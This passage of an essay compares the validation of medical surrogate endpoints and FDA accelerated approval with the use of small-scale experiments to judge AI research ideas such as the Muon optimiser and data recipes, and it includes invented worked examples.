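These studies used different batch sizes and training data, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, two groups using different methods kept most of an advantage that had seemed to disappear, which is good evidence that much of the fading came from the settings. The evidence is weaker for the largest models. Wen, Dang and colleagues also found an advantage at 8 billion parameters, but they chose the settings of both runs by hand. Developers have trained a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, with a variant of Muon. This shows that Muon works at that size, but not that it was faster, since there was no matching AdamW run.

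Untuned comparisons can show the wrong trend. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as training goes on. With shared settings, it beat ordinary Muon by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of error in predicting text. Tuning both versions removed about 90% of that gap. As the models grew about eightfold, the untuned gap shrank from 0.035 to 0.024, while the tuned gap grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. Someone with only the untuned results would have concluded that the benefit fades as models grow. The evidence is thin, since the models had at most 15 million active parameters and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes.

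### Rankings that reverse

Vision transformers are a well-known example of a reversal. A convolutional network, the older design for recognising images, has some built-in assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns most of the relationships between them from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2020, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but more accurate after training on 300 million.

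A pair of invented error rates shows how this can happen without any mistake in the small experiment. Let $n$ be the number of training images in millions:

$$\text{older method: } 20 + \frac{30}{n} \qquad \text{newer method: } 10 + \frac{60}{n}$$

With one million images, the older method has an error rate of 50% and the newer one 70%. They tie at three million, and at thirty million the older method's error rate is 21% and the newer one's is 12%. Repeating the one-million-image experiment a hundred times would only make researchers more confident in choosing the older method, even though the newer one does better with thirty million images.

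The original comparison made the vision transformer look more dependent on huge datasets than it was. Within months, researchers at Facebook made it competitive using the smaller dataset alone, largely by training it on many altered copies of the images. As with Muon, the early comparison had partly measured the training recipe.

A similar reversal occurred recently with optimisers. Wen, Hall and colleagues trained models on one to eight times the amount of text usually considered efficient, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Muon was the best optimiser up to four times that amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, Soap was still ahead on a 300-million-parameter model. The researchers conjecture that Soap and Kron benefit from keeping a running record of how much each gradient varies, which becomes more useful when training lasts longer.

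The ranking of optimisers can also change during training. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the optimisers' error curves may cross several times as they do. Hyperball, for example, starts slightly worse than ordinary weight decay and overtakes it as the learning rate falls. Wen, Hall and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

A time limit further complicates the comparison, because Muon needs more computation per step than AdamW. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the two on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon ended with a lower error at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the intermediate levels of error in less time. In one of their tasks, Si and colleagues scored each idea by its error after 25 minutes. This limit favours methods that progress quickly early on, and a generator trained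 on such scores would learn to propose more of them.

One attempt per idea may also be too few. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons using equal amounts of data. But with only one randomly chosen combination of settings, the expected shortfall in performance was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. An automated executor that runs each idea once would tend to underrate ideas that need careful tuning. In this study, AdamW was also faster in wall-clock time on language models, although the reference version of Muon took up over half of the training time, which better code could reduce.

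### What the two errors cost

A false success is usually discovered if somebody scales it up. Muon's shrinking advantage is well documented because researchers kept testing it in larger models. A good idea that fails its early test normally isn't tested again, so nobody learns that the decision was wrong. Doctors know about missed benefits such as those of interferon-gamma and beta-blockers because somebody measured the final outcome anyway, so we can't tell from them how common such misses are.

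In *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, Burt, Button and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to estimate how many effective drugs are lost in trials. They simulated 100 drugs entering phase 2, 25 of them effective. They assumed that phase 2 trials detect an effective drug half the time and wrongly pass 5% of the ineffective ones. Under these assumptions, phase 2 rejects 12.5 of the 25 effective drugs and phase 3 rejects another 2.4, so 14.9 never reach patients. Almost no ineffective drug gets through both phases.

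Each phase 3 programme costs $163 million in the simulation, and each successful drug returns $2.5 billion. An effective drug has a 0.81 chance of passing phase 3, so dropping one by mistake forgoes

$$0.81 \times 2{,}500 - 163 \approx 1{,}860$$

million dollars on average. That is about eleven times the cost of taking an ineffective drug through phase 3. By the same arithmetic, a candidate is worth testing in phase 3 if its chance of being effective is above $163/2{,}025$, or 8%.

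The most profitable plan in the simulation was therefore a lenient one, with larger phase 2 trials that caught 95% of effective drugs and let through 20% of ineffective ones. Profit rose by 77%, although the trials cost more than twice as much. Much of this gain depends on the assumed return of $2.5 billion. When Burt and colleagues assumed that only 10% of drugs entering phase 2 were effective, increasing phase 2 sensitivity alone paid off only if the cost per patient was fairly low.

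The simulation is a reasonable argument for generous screening when a reliable final test follows. It doesn't apply to cases like CAST, where doctors had not waited for that test. Larger phase 2 trials also reduce only the misses caused by random error. A trial of interferon-gamma ten times as large would still have missed the benefit, because it would still have measured superoxide.

Even a trial of the final outcome can leave it unclear whether a benefit was missed. *Beyond the P Value* discusses a liver cancer trial in which median survival was 21.2 months with two drugs and 19 months with one of them alone. The P value was 0.023, above the trial's significance threshold of 0.019. The paper classes this as a false negative, meaning that an effective treatment narrowly failed its test, but the trial alone can't show whether that is right.

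There seem to be no comparable figures for AI research ideas. Lenient early screening would make sense where a full-scale test costs little compared with the value of a good idea, and strict screening where one test takes up much of a laboratory's computing budget. Training an idea generator on early scores adds a risk that a drug company doesn't face. A company that drops a compound keeps the trial results and can return to it, but a low reward makes the generator less likely to propose similar ideas, including good ones that scored badly because their code crashed or the run ended too soon. Later versions may not produce those ideas at all.

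## How medicine tests a surrogate

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate endpoint and criteria for testing whether a measurement qualifies. Other statisticians found faults in the criteria and developed new tests. One accepted approach today is to compare results across many trials, because a single trial contains too little information to test a surrogate.

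### Prentice's criteria

Prentice wanted a test of the surrogate to give the same answer as a test of the final outcome. If a treatment has no effect on one, it should have no effect on the other. With $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the final outcome, his criteria are:

- $T$ affects $S$.
- $T$ affects $Y$.
- $S$ is associated with $Y$.
- Among patients with the same $S$, knowing $T$ tells nothing more about $Y$, or $P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$.

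The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. In Baker and Kramer's graph, a surrogate meets this criterion when treated and untreated patients lie on the same line.

In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) applied the criteria to a trial of interferon-alpha for macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The final outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months.

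| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines at six months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among those who had lost two at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among those who had not | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Interferon harmed patients' vision, and the surrogate showed this six months early. The first three criteria clearly hold. The bottom two rows address the fourth by comparing patients with the same surrogate result. The remaining differences could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34).

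That isn't enough to validate the surrogate, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. A smaller trial would have been even less likely to find one. The fourth criterion can therefore only rule out a surrogate.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers should instead estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains:

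$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the final outcome, and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If no effect remains, the proportion explained is 1. Freedman and his colleagues would accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit for this proportion was above some high value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In the eye trial, interferon multiplied the odds of losing three lines by 1.93, or by 1.44 after adjusting for the surrogate. The effects are the logarithms of these odds ratios, 0.66 and 0.36, so the proportion explained is $1 - 0.36/0.66 = 0.45$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that even a trial with ten times as many patients and the same percentages would have given an interval from 0.22 to 0.75.

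The estimate is unstable because it divides by $\beta$, which most trials measure imprecisely. Freedman and his co-workers calculated that $\beta$ should be more than four times its standard error. Few trials find such a clear effect on the final outcome, and there is less need for a surrogate when they do.

The "proportion" can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The invented drug from earlier, which lowered a blood marker but caused fatal bleeding, had a total effect of 3 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Its effect after adjusting for the marker is the 9 bleeding deaths, so

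$$PE = 1 - \frac{9}{3} = -2$$

If the dose is doubled and bleeding deaths stay the same, the total effect is −3 and the proportion explained is $1 - 9/(-3) = 4$. The marker does not capture the 9 bleeding deaths at either dose, but doubling the dose changes the proportion explained from −200% to 400%.

Buyse and Molenberghs recommended reporting two other numbers. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial it was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association measures how strongly the surrogate and outcome are related among patients on the same treatment. It was an odds ratio of 18.5, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. Patients' vision at six months was clearly a good guide to their vision at one year, but the trial gave only a rough idea of how a drug's effect at six months would relate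 to its effect at one year.

### Principal surrogates

Adjusting for a surrogate can also make a comparison unfair, because the treatment has already changed the surrogate. Suppose a drug shrinks most tumours. The treated patients who still have large tumours mostly have resistant disease, while the untreated patients with large tumours include many whose tumours the drug would have shrunk. If the treated patients with large tumours die sooner than the untreated ones, the cause may be their resistant disease rather than the drug.

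Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002. For each patient, let $S(1)$ be the value the surrogate would take with treatment and $S(0)$ the value it would take without. Treatment can't change this pair, so it is fair to compare treated and untreated patients who share the same pair. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, require two things of a good "principal surrogate". The treatment should have no average effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without treatment, and it should have an average effect in patients whose surrogate would change by more than some amount.

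Investigators see only one of the two values for each patient. HIV vaccine trials avoid half of this problem because hardly anyone given a placebo develops an immune response to HIV, so $S(0)$ is practically the same for everybody. Gilbert and Hudgens estimate the missing $S(1)$ in the placebo group from a measurement taken before vaccination, using its relationship to the immune response in vaccinated people. They have to assume that once $S(1)$ is known, the earlier measurement doesn't further help predict the risk of infection.

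AI researchers have an advantage here, because they can train the same model with and without a proposed change and observe both results.

### CD4 counts across 16 trials

One trial gives one treatment effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, so it can't show whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. Taken literally, Prentice's definition also requires many trials, with the surrogate and the outcome agreeing in each.

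Fleming and DeMets report such a tally for CD4 counts in 16 large HIV trials, where the clinical outcome was progression to AIDS or death.

| | Treatment improved the clinical outcome | Treatment did not |
|---|---|---|
| CD4 count significantly better | 7 trials | 6 trials |
| CD4 count not significantly better | 1 trial | 2 trials |

Half of the treatments helped patients, as did 54% of the 13 that improved CD4 counts. The CD4 result matched the clinical result in 9 of the 16 trials, which Fleming and DeMets compare to tossing a coin. The CD4 result was no more reliable for survival alone. CD4 counts were significantly better in two of the four trials where treatment prolonged life and in six of the seven where it had no effect on survival.

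These are strong reasons not to approve an HIV drug on its CD4 result alone, but the tally is a crude measure of how much CD4 counts can predict. It counts a small rise in CD4 cells the same as a large one, and it treats a real benefit as absent if the trial was too small to detect it. Buyse and Molenberghs criticised Prentice's definition for the same reliance on significance tests.

### One point per trial

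A better method uses the size of each effect. Buyse, Molenberghs and three co-workers published it in 2000, and Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, credit them with separating individual-level from trial-level association. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, the model is

$$S_{ij} = s_i + \Delta S_i\,T_{ij} + e_{ij}, \qquad Y_{ij} = y_i + \Delta Y_i\,T_{ij} + u_{ij}$$

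where $T_{ij}$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and $s_i$ and $y_i$ are the averages without treatment. $\Delta S_i$ and $\Delta Y_i$ are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in that trial. The last terms, $e_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$, are the patient's departures from the average of their group.

Individual-level association is the squared correlation between $e$ and $u$. It is high if patients with unusually good surrogate values also have unusually good outcomes. To find the trial-level association, researchers plot one point per trial and fit a line:

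$$\Delta Y_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,\Delta S_i + \text{error}_i$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\Delta Y$ that the line explains. (The original model also uses $s_i$ to predict $\Delta Y_i$.) The two associations can differ greatly when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as with HDL cholesterol.

Suppose that six trials of similar drugs had these invented results.

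| Trial | Fall in blood marker (units) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 11 |
| D | 8 | 13 |
| E | 10 | 15 |
| F | 12 | 20 |

The average fall in the marker is 7 units, and the average number of deaths prevented is 10. The best-fitting line is

$$\Delta Y = -4 + 2\,\Delta S$$

The squared differences between the numbers of deaths prevented and their average add up to 320. The squared differences from the fitted line add up to 40, so the trial-level $R^2$ is $1 - 40/320 = 0.875$.

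### The surrogate threshold effect

According to the line, a drug that lowers the marker by 2 units prevents no deaths, and any larger fall should save lives. But the trials don't lie exactly on the line, and six trials are too few to fix its position precisely. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse therefore introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a benefit with reasonable confidence, which usually means that the whole 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome is above zero.

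For a new drug that lowers the marker by $x$ units, the interval is

$$-4 + 2x \;\pm\; 2.78 \times 3.16 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{(x-7)^2}{70}}$$

The 3.16 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, $\sqrt{40/4}$. The 2.78 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with six trials, and 70 is the sum of squared deviations of the six marker reductions from their average of 7. A drug that lowers the marker by 5 units should prevent 6 deaths per 1,000, but the interval runs from 4 extra deaths to 16 prevented. At 8 units, it runs from about 2 to 22 prevented. The threshold is about 6.7 units, where the lower end of the interval reaches zero.

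More trials would lower the threshold, but only to a point. If the line and the scatter around it were known exactly, the threshold would still be about 5.1 units, because the same fall in the marker would still save more lives with some drugs than with others. The chance that a drug does harm would then be

$$P(\text{harm}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{-4 + 2x}{3.16}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fall of 4 units would leave a 10% chance of harm. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe a more general version of this formula, which also allows for error in the new trial's estimate of the effect on the surrogate.

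Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues check a surrogate by hiding the final result of one trial, predicting it from the others, and repeating this for every trial (*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, 2015). In the invented data, five of the six results fall inside their prediction intervals. The exception is trial B, where the interval predicted from the other five trials is 1 to 11 deaths prevented, but the drug caused one extra death.

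Dropping trial B as an outlier would raise $R^2$ to 0.97 and lower the threshold to about 3.2 units. Trial B's drug, which lowered the marker by 4 units, would then have passed.

### One that passed and one that failed

Buyse and colleagues compare two breast cancer surrogates that both predicted patients' outcomes well. One was pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. Patients with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse, other cancer events or death than those without. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably delay these events more (trial-level $R^2$ = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

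The trials tested very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer, so the surrogate might work better in a narrower setting. But an individual-level association alone doesn't justify using complete response as a surrogate, although its defenders have argued that it does.

The surrogate that passed was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients in total, its trial-level $R^2$ for overall survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00). It also saves a lot of time, because about 20% of these patients have relapsed or died after 6 years, while it takes 13 years for 20% to have died.

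This result is less impressive than the $R^2$ suggests, because the analysis excluded one outlying trial and because disease-free survival counts deaths, so the final outcome is part of the surrogate. Still, most patients relapse before they die, and even the lower confidence limit is far above the estimate for complete response.

Buyse and colleagues list similar successes in colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma after surgery, and in prostate cancer that has not spread. In advanced disease, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival have failed as surrogates for overall survival in most solid tumours tested with individual patient data. Whether a surrogate works can therefore depend on the stage of the disease.

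### Using the surrogate for a new treatment

Validation applies only to the treatments in the trials. A drug that works in a new way may have a different direct effect on the outcome, which the old trials would not reveal. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which had reduced strokes and heart attacks in a large trial. They doubted that it was reliable for calcium channel blockers, a newer class that doctors were prescribing to lower blood pressure, because early studies suggested that these drugs might cause heart attacks.

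That fear proved largely wrong. The ALLHAT trial, which reported in 2002, found about as many heart attacks and deaths on the calcium channel blocker amlodipine as on a diuretic. But patients on amlodipine had more heart failure, which blood pressure readings would not have predicted.

Transportability is the statistical term for the assumption that a relationship found in an old study holds in a new one. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both groups, the treatment must improve the surrogate, and treated patients must do no worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Investigators can check the first and third conditions only in the old study, where they measured the final outcome.

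Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how far the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome would have to change before the new treatment did harm. They generate many altered versions of the curves that link the two in the old study, then combine each version with the surrogate values from the new study to calculate a possible treatment effect. The share of these effects that are harmful indicates the risk of the paradox.

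In an invented example, the old curves predict a benefit of 3 points. If uncertainty about the relationship gives that prediction a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of harm is about 7%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it is 23%. The surrogate data can't show which standard deviation is right, so the answer depends on a judgement about how different the new treatment is. The method is therefore more useful for finding fragile conclusions than for proving that a treatment is safe.

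*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends this approach to several earlier trials. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) tries to find surrogates that stay aligned with the outcome across a range of populations. But *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) points out that a treatment's direct effect on the outcome can make an optimal surrogate impossible to find.

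A new trial may also enrol different patients. Li and Wei (2026) warn in *SurroPilot* that a surrogate can work in a whole population but fail in a subgroup, so it could mislead in a trial that enrols more people from that subgroup, even if the drug is the same.

### Treating each research idea as a trial

An AI laboratory can apply the same analysis to its own records. Each past idea is one trial, its improvement over the existing method in a small experiment is $\Delta S$, and its improvement at full scale is $\Delta Y$. The threshold is the small-scale gain an idea needs before researchers can expect it to help at full scale. The laboratory also has to run full-scale tests of some ideas that did poorly in the small experiment, because otherwise the points cover too narrow a range to estimate the line well.

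In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) collected results of this kind for training data. They took 25 data recipes, or ways of selecting and filtering text, and trained language models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each. They then checked whether the recipe with the better average score on ten multiple-choice tests in a small model also had the better average in the largest one. They trained the largest models three times with different random starting conditions so that one lucky run would not decide the winner.

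Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 were judged wrongly, compared with 150 for random guessing. The number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so a 150-million-parameter run needed roughly 2% of the computation of a full run.

This accuracy can be put on roughly the same scale as the medical results. If 80% of pairs are in the right order, the rank correlation known as Kendall's tau is $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. For normally distributed effects, that corresponds to

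$$R^2 = \sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \times 0.6\right) \approx 0.65$$

This figure is below the 0.85 for disease-free survival but far above the 0.03 for complete response. The conversion is rough, and random variation between runs probably lowers the figure. Scores for the same recipe at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests, so some of the wrong choices may have been between almost equally good recipes.

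Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes, which could in principle predict reversals like the vision transformer's. None of them gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

Changing the surrogate helped more. On two programming tests, small models solved so few problems that their scores were almost useless for choosing a recipe. When researchers instead measured how much probability the small models gave to the correct answer, they could predict the better recipe about 80% of the time. This change did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests. How easily researchers could predict the winner also depended on the final test. They needed very little computation for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but the winner on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hard to predict until the models were nearly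 full size.

The 80% figure applies to choices like those in the study. Many of the recipes were variants of the same few collections, all the models had the same ratio of training text to parameters, and even the largest model was small. A new optimiser changes training by a different mechanism, so its small-scale gain could predict large-scale results better or worse than a data recipe's gain does. Muon's results show that much can also depend on the settings.

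DataDecide provides trial-level evidence for choosing between two existing recipes, because each recipe is a treatment. When a laboratory instead trains an idea generator by rewarding small-scale results, the training is the treatment and the ideas are the patients. DataDecide's 80% is then only an individual-level association, which complete response also had. A trial-level test would compare several generators trained in different ways. For each generator, researchers would measure how much training improved the average result of its ideas, both in small experiments and at full scale, and plot the two improvements as one point.

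## Provisional drug approval and later confirmation

Validating a surrogate takes many finished trials. For a new kind of drug, or a disease that no drug treats well, those trials usually don't exist yet. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug based on an unproven surrogate, require the company to test the drug further, and cancel the approval if the test fails.

### How accelerated approval works

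The FDA's provisional approval procedure, called accelerated approval, covers serious diseases with few good treatments. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces it to the AIDS epidemic, when the usual trial standards kept new drugs from people who were dying. The company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, the grade below "validated" in the FDA-NIH glossary. It may then sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial. If that trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one; otherwise, the FDA can withdraw it. According to FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025), the original rule also let the FDA withdraw approval if a company failed to pursue the trial with due diligence.

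In 2022 a government inspector found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials and that companies had fallen behind schedule on the trials for 35 of them. Congress changed the law that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it can withdraw approvals faster. Companies have to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

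The 2022 law is in force, and the FDA has explained in two non-binding draft documents how it plans to use these powers. Under the first, from December 2024, it would set conditions such as enrolment targets by the day of approval, as RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports. The second, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), covers the timing of trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list its three criteria: a realistic completion date, evidence of progress toward it, and patients already enrolling. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* adds that the agency may sometimes want enrolment finished, and may make exceptions for rare diseases. Anbil's *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (2026) reports that no final version had appeared by May 2026.

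### Patients who cannot wait

The best argument for accelerated approval is that many patients would die before a confirmatory trial finished. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a trial in which half of the patients on standard chemotherapy lived less than 10.7 months. A cancer drug typically takes about three years to go from accelerated to regular approval, which is longer than most of these patients live.

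HIV drugs are the pathway's clearest success. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was a much better surrogate than the CD4 count. At first, companies had to confirm their drugs in trials that counted AIDS illnesses and deaths. Several of these trials showed that drugs that lowered viral load more also delayed illness more, and the FDA then began to accept viral load for both provisional approval and confirmation. Under its 2002 guidance, a drug could get accelerated approval after 24 weeks of viral suppression and regular approval after 48. The confirmatory test was then only a longer version of the first, which was reasonable because earlier trials had already checked the surrogate against the final outcome.

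Early access to cancer drugs has had a large but uneven benefit. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020 and gained 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and only 45% of the patients received a drug that prolongs survival. The estimate assumes that Medicare patients benefited as much as trial participants.

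In interviews reported in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, some patients thought the FDA approved drugs too slowly, while others thought it approved them too quickly. Several wanted evidence on survival or quality of life before approval, even if that took longer.

### What became of 166 cancer approvals

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed every accelerated approval the FDA granted for cancer from 1992 to 2022. Each approval covers a particular use, so one drug can have several and lose only some of them. By August 2024, 102 of the 166 approvals had become regular approvals (61%), 30 had been withdrawn (18%) and 34 were still provisional (20%). The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

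Conversion doesn't mean that a drug helps patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials (33%) showed a survival gain. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 (40%) showed an improvement. If none of the 30 withdrawn uses prolonged life, 34 of the 132 settled cases, or about a quarter, have a proven survival gain.

One reason is that many confirmatory trials don't use survival as their main measure. Naci and colleagues cite a finding that the confirmatory trial also relied on a surrogate for more than half of accelerated approvals. Another reason is that patients in the comparison group often get the new drug later, as in Concorde. The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* counted 392 cancer approvals of all kinds from 2006 to 2023 and found a survival benefit for 32%.

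Withdrawals of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs used to be rare. FDA's *Withdrawn* lists six from 2011 to 2013, none for the next six years, and then 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. The FDA approved Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. In its confirmatory trial of 724 people, median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 on chemotherapy, and the FDA withdrew the approval in September 2026. Zepzelca caused serious side effects in fewer patients than chemotherapy did (35% against 64%), so it had some benefit, but not the longer survival that the trial was meant to confirm.

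### Flosequinan and the PI3K inhibitors

Flosequinan is a heart failure drug that widens blood vessels so the heart has less work to do. Fleming and DeMets report that the FDA approved it because it improved exercise tolerance in patients whom other drugs had not helped, on the condition that a trial measure its effect on deaths. One such trial, PROFILE, was already running. It found that flosequinan raised the risk of death (relative risk 1.43), and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Some patients were probably harmed before then, but PROFILE could expose the danger sooner than a trial started after the drug went on sale.

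PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that helps cancerous white blood cells survive. The FDA gave four of them accelerated approval for slow-growing lymphomas, based on the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Among patients with follicular lymphoma who took idelalisib, the first of the four, tumours shrank in 54%. The trials had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the drugs increased deaths.

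| Drug | Accelerated approval | Withdrawal | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib | July 2014 | February 2022 | 7.6 |
| Copanlisib | September 2017 | March 2024 | 6.5 |
| Duvelisib | September 2018 | December 2021 | 3.2 |
| Umbralisib | February 2021 | May 2022 | 1.3 |

The FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022) describes six later randomised trials with worrying survival results. Investigators stopped three trials of idelalisib combined with other drugs because more patients were dying in the idelalisib groups, mostly of infections. In one, according to FDA slides, 12 of 157 patients on idelalisib died, compared with 4 of 154 in the comparison group (hazard ratio 3.34, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 10.39). A combination containing umbralisib cut the rate of progression or death by 45%, but its hazard ratio for death alone was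 1.10 (0.75 to 1.59). The BELLINI trial of venetoclax also found a better surrogate result alongside a worrying number of deaths.

Neither the umbralisib result nor the duvelisib result, a hazard ratio for death of 1.09 (0.79 to 1.51), would prove much by itself. The repeated pattern across trials swayed the FDA, which called it unprecedented in oncology. Most of these trials tested combinations or enrolled patients with a related leukaemia, so they are indirect evidence about the approved uses. Still, the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers need randomised data, as Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes for Requiring Randomized Data* reports.

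Idelalisib and umbralisib also show how much the timing of a trial matters. The FDA had required a trial to find a safer dose of idelalisib for follicular lymphoma, because lower doses had also shrunk tumours. That trial fell behind several times, had trouble enrolling patients and was still unfinished when the approval ended. Patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. For umbralisib, a large randomised trial was well advanced before the drug went on sale, and growing evidence from it led to the end of the approval within 16 months.

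### When a condition is missing

Provisional approval works when the company and the FDA agree on the confirmatory trial in advance, the trial is already under way and has a deadline, and the FDA actually withdraws approval if the drug fails.

Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to matter a great deal. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the time of approval and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Some of this difference may reflect the drugs, because a company with a promising drug has more reason to start its trial early. Drugs that prolonged survival also converted sooner (2.2 years against 3.7), so a long delay is weak evidence that a drug doesn't prolong survival.

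Eteplirsen shows that a drug can stay on the market after its maker misses the deadline for confirming its benefit. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which muscles lack the protein dystrophin. Important FDA staff thought that a drug would need to restore dystrophin to at least 10% of its normal level to be reasonably likely to help. The level stayed below 1% in trials of eteplirsen, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that its maker, Sarepta, failed to produce confirmatory data in the time allowed and was still selling the drug in 2026. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many of the studies companies are supposed to run on medical products after approval are behind schedule or overdue.

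The confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, did finish. On its main measure, a 34-point scale of movement, children's scores rose by 2.6 points with Elevidys and 1.9 with placebo, a difference that chance could explain. In 2024 the FDA nevertheless gave the therapy full approval for children who could walk and extended its use to those who couldn't. Families argued that gains on secondary measures, such as the time a child takes to stand up, mattered to them. That may be true, but some FDA reviewers thought those gains could be due to chance. Two patients who couldn't walk later died of liver failure, and in November 2025 the agency removed the approval for that group.

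A company can also keep selling a drug while it contests a withdrawal, though companies have contested only three. The FDA took 11 months to remove Avastin's approval for breast cancer and 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Removing Pepaxto, a myeloma drug, took seven months under the 2022 law. Doctors sometimes respond to negative trial results on their own. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that use of several cancer drugs fell after negative confirmatory trials, even though the drugs remained on sale for other diseases.

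### A provisional reward for research ideas

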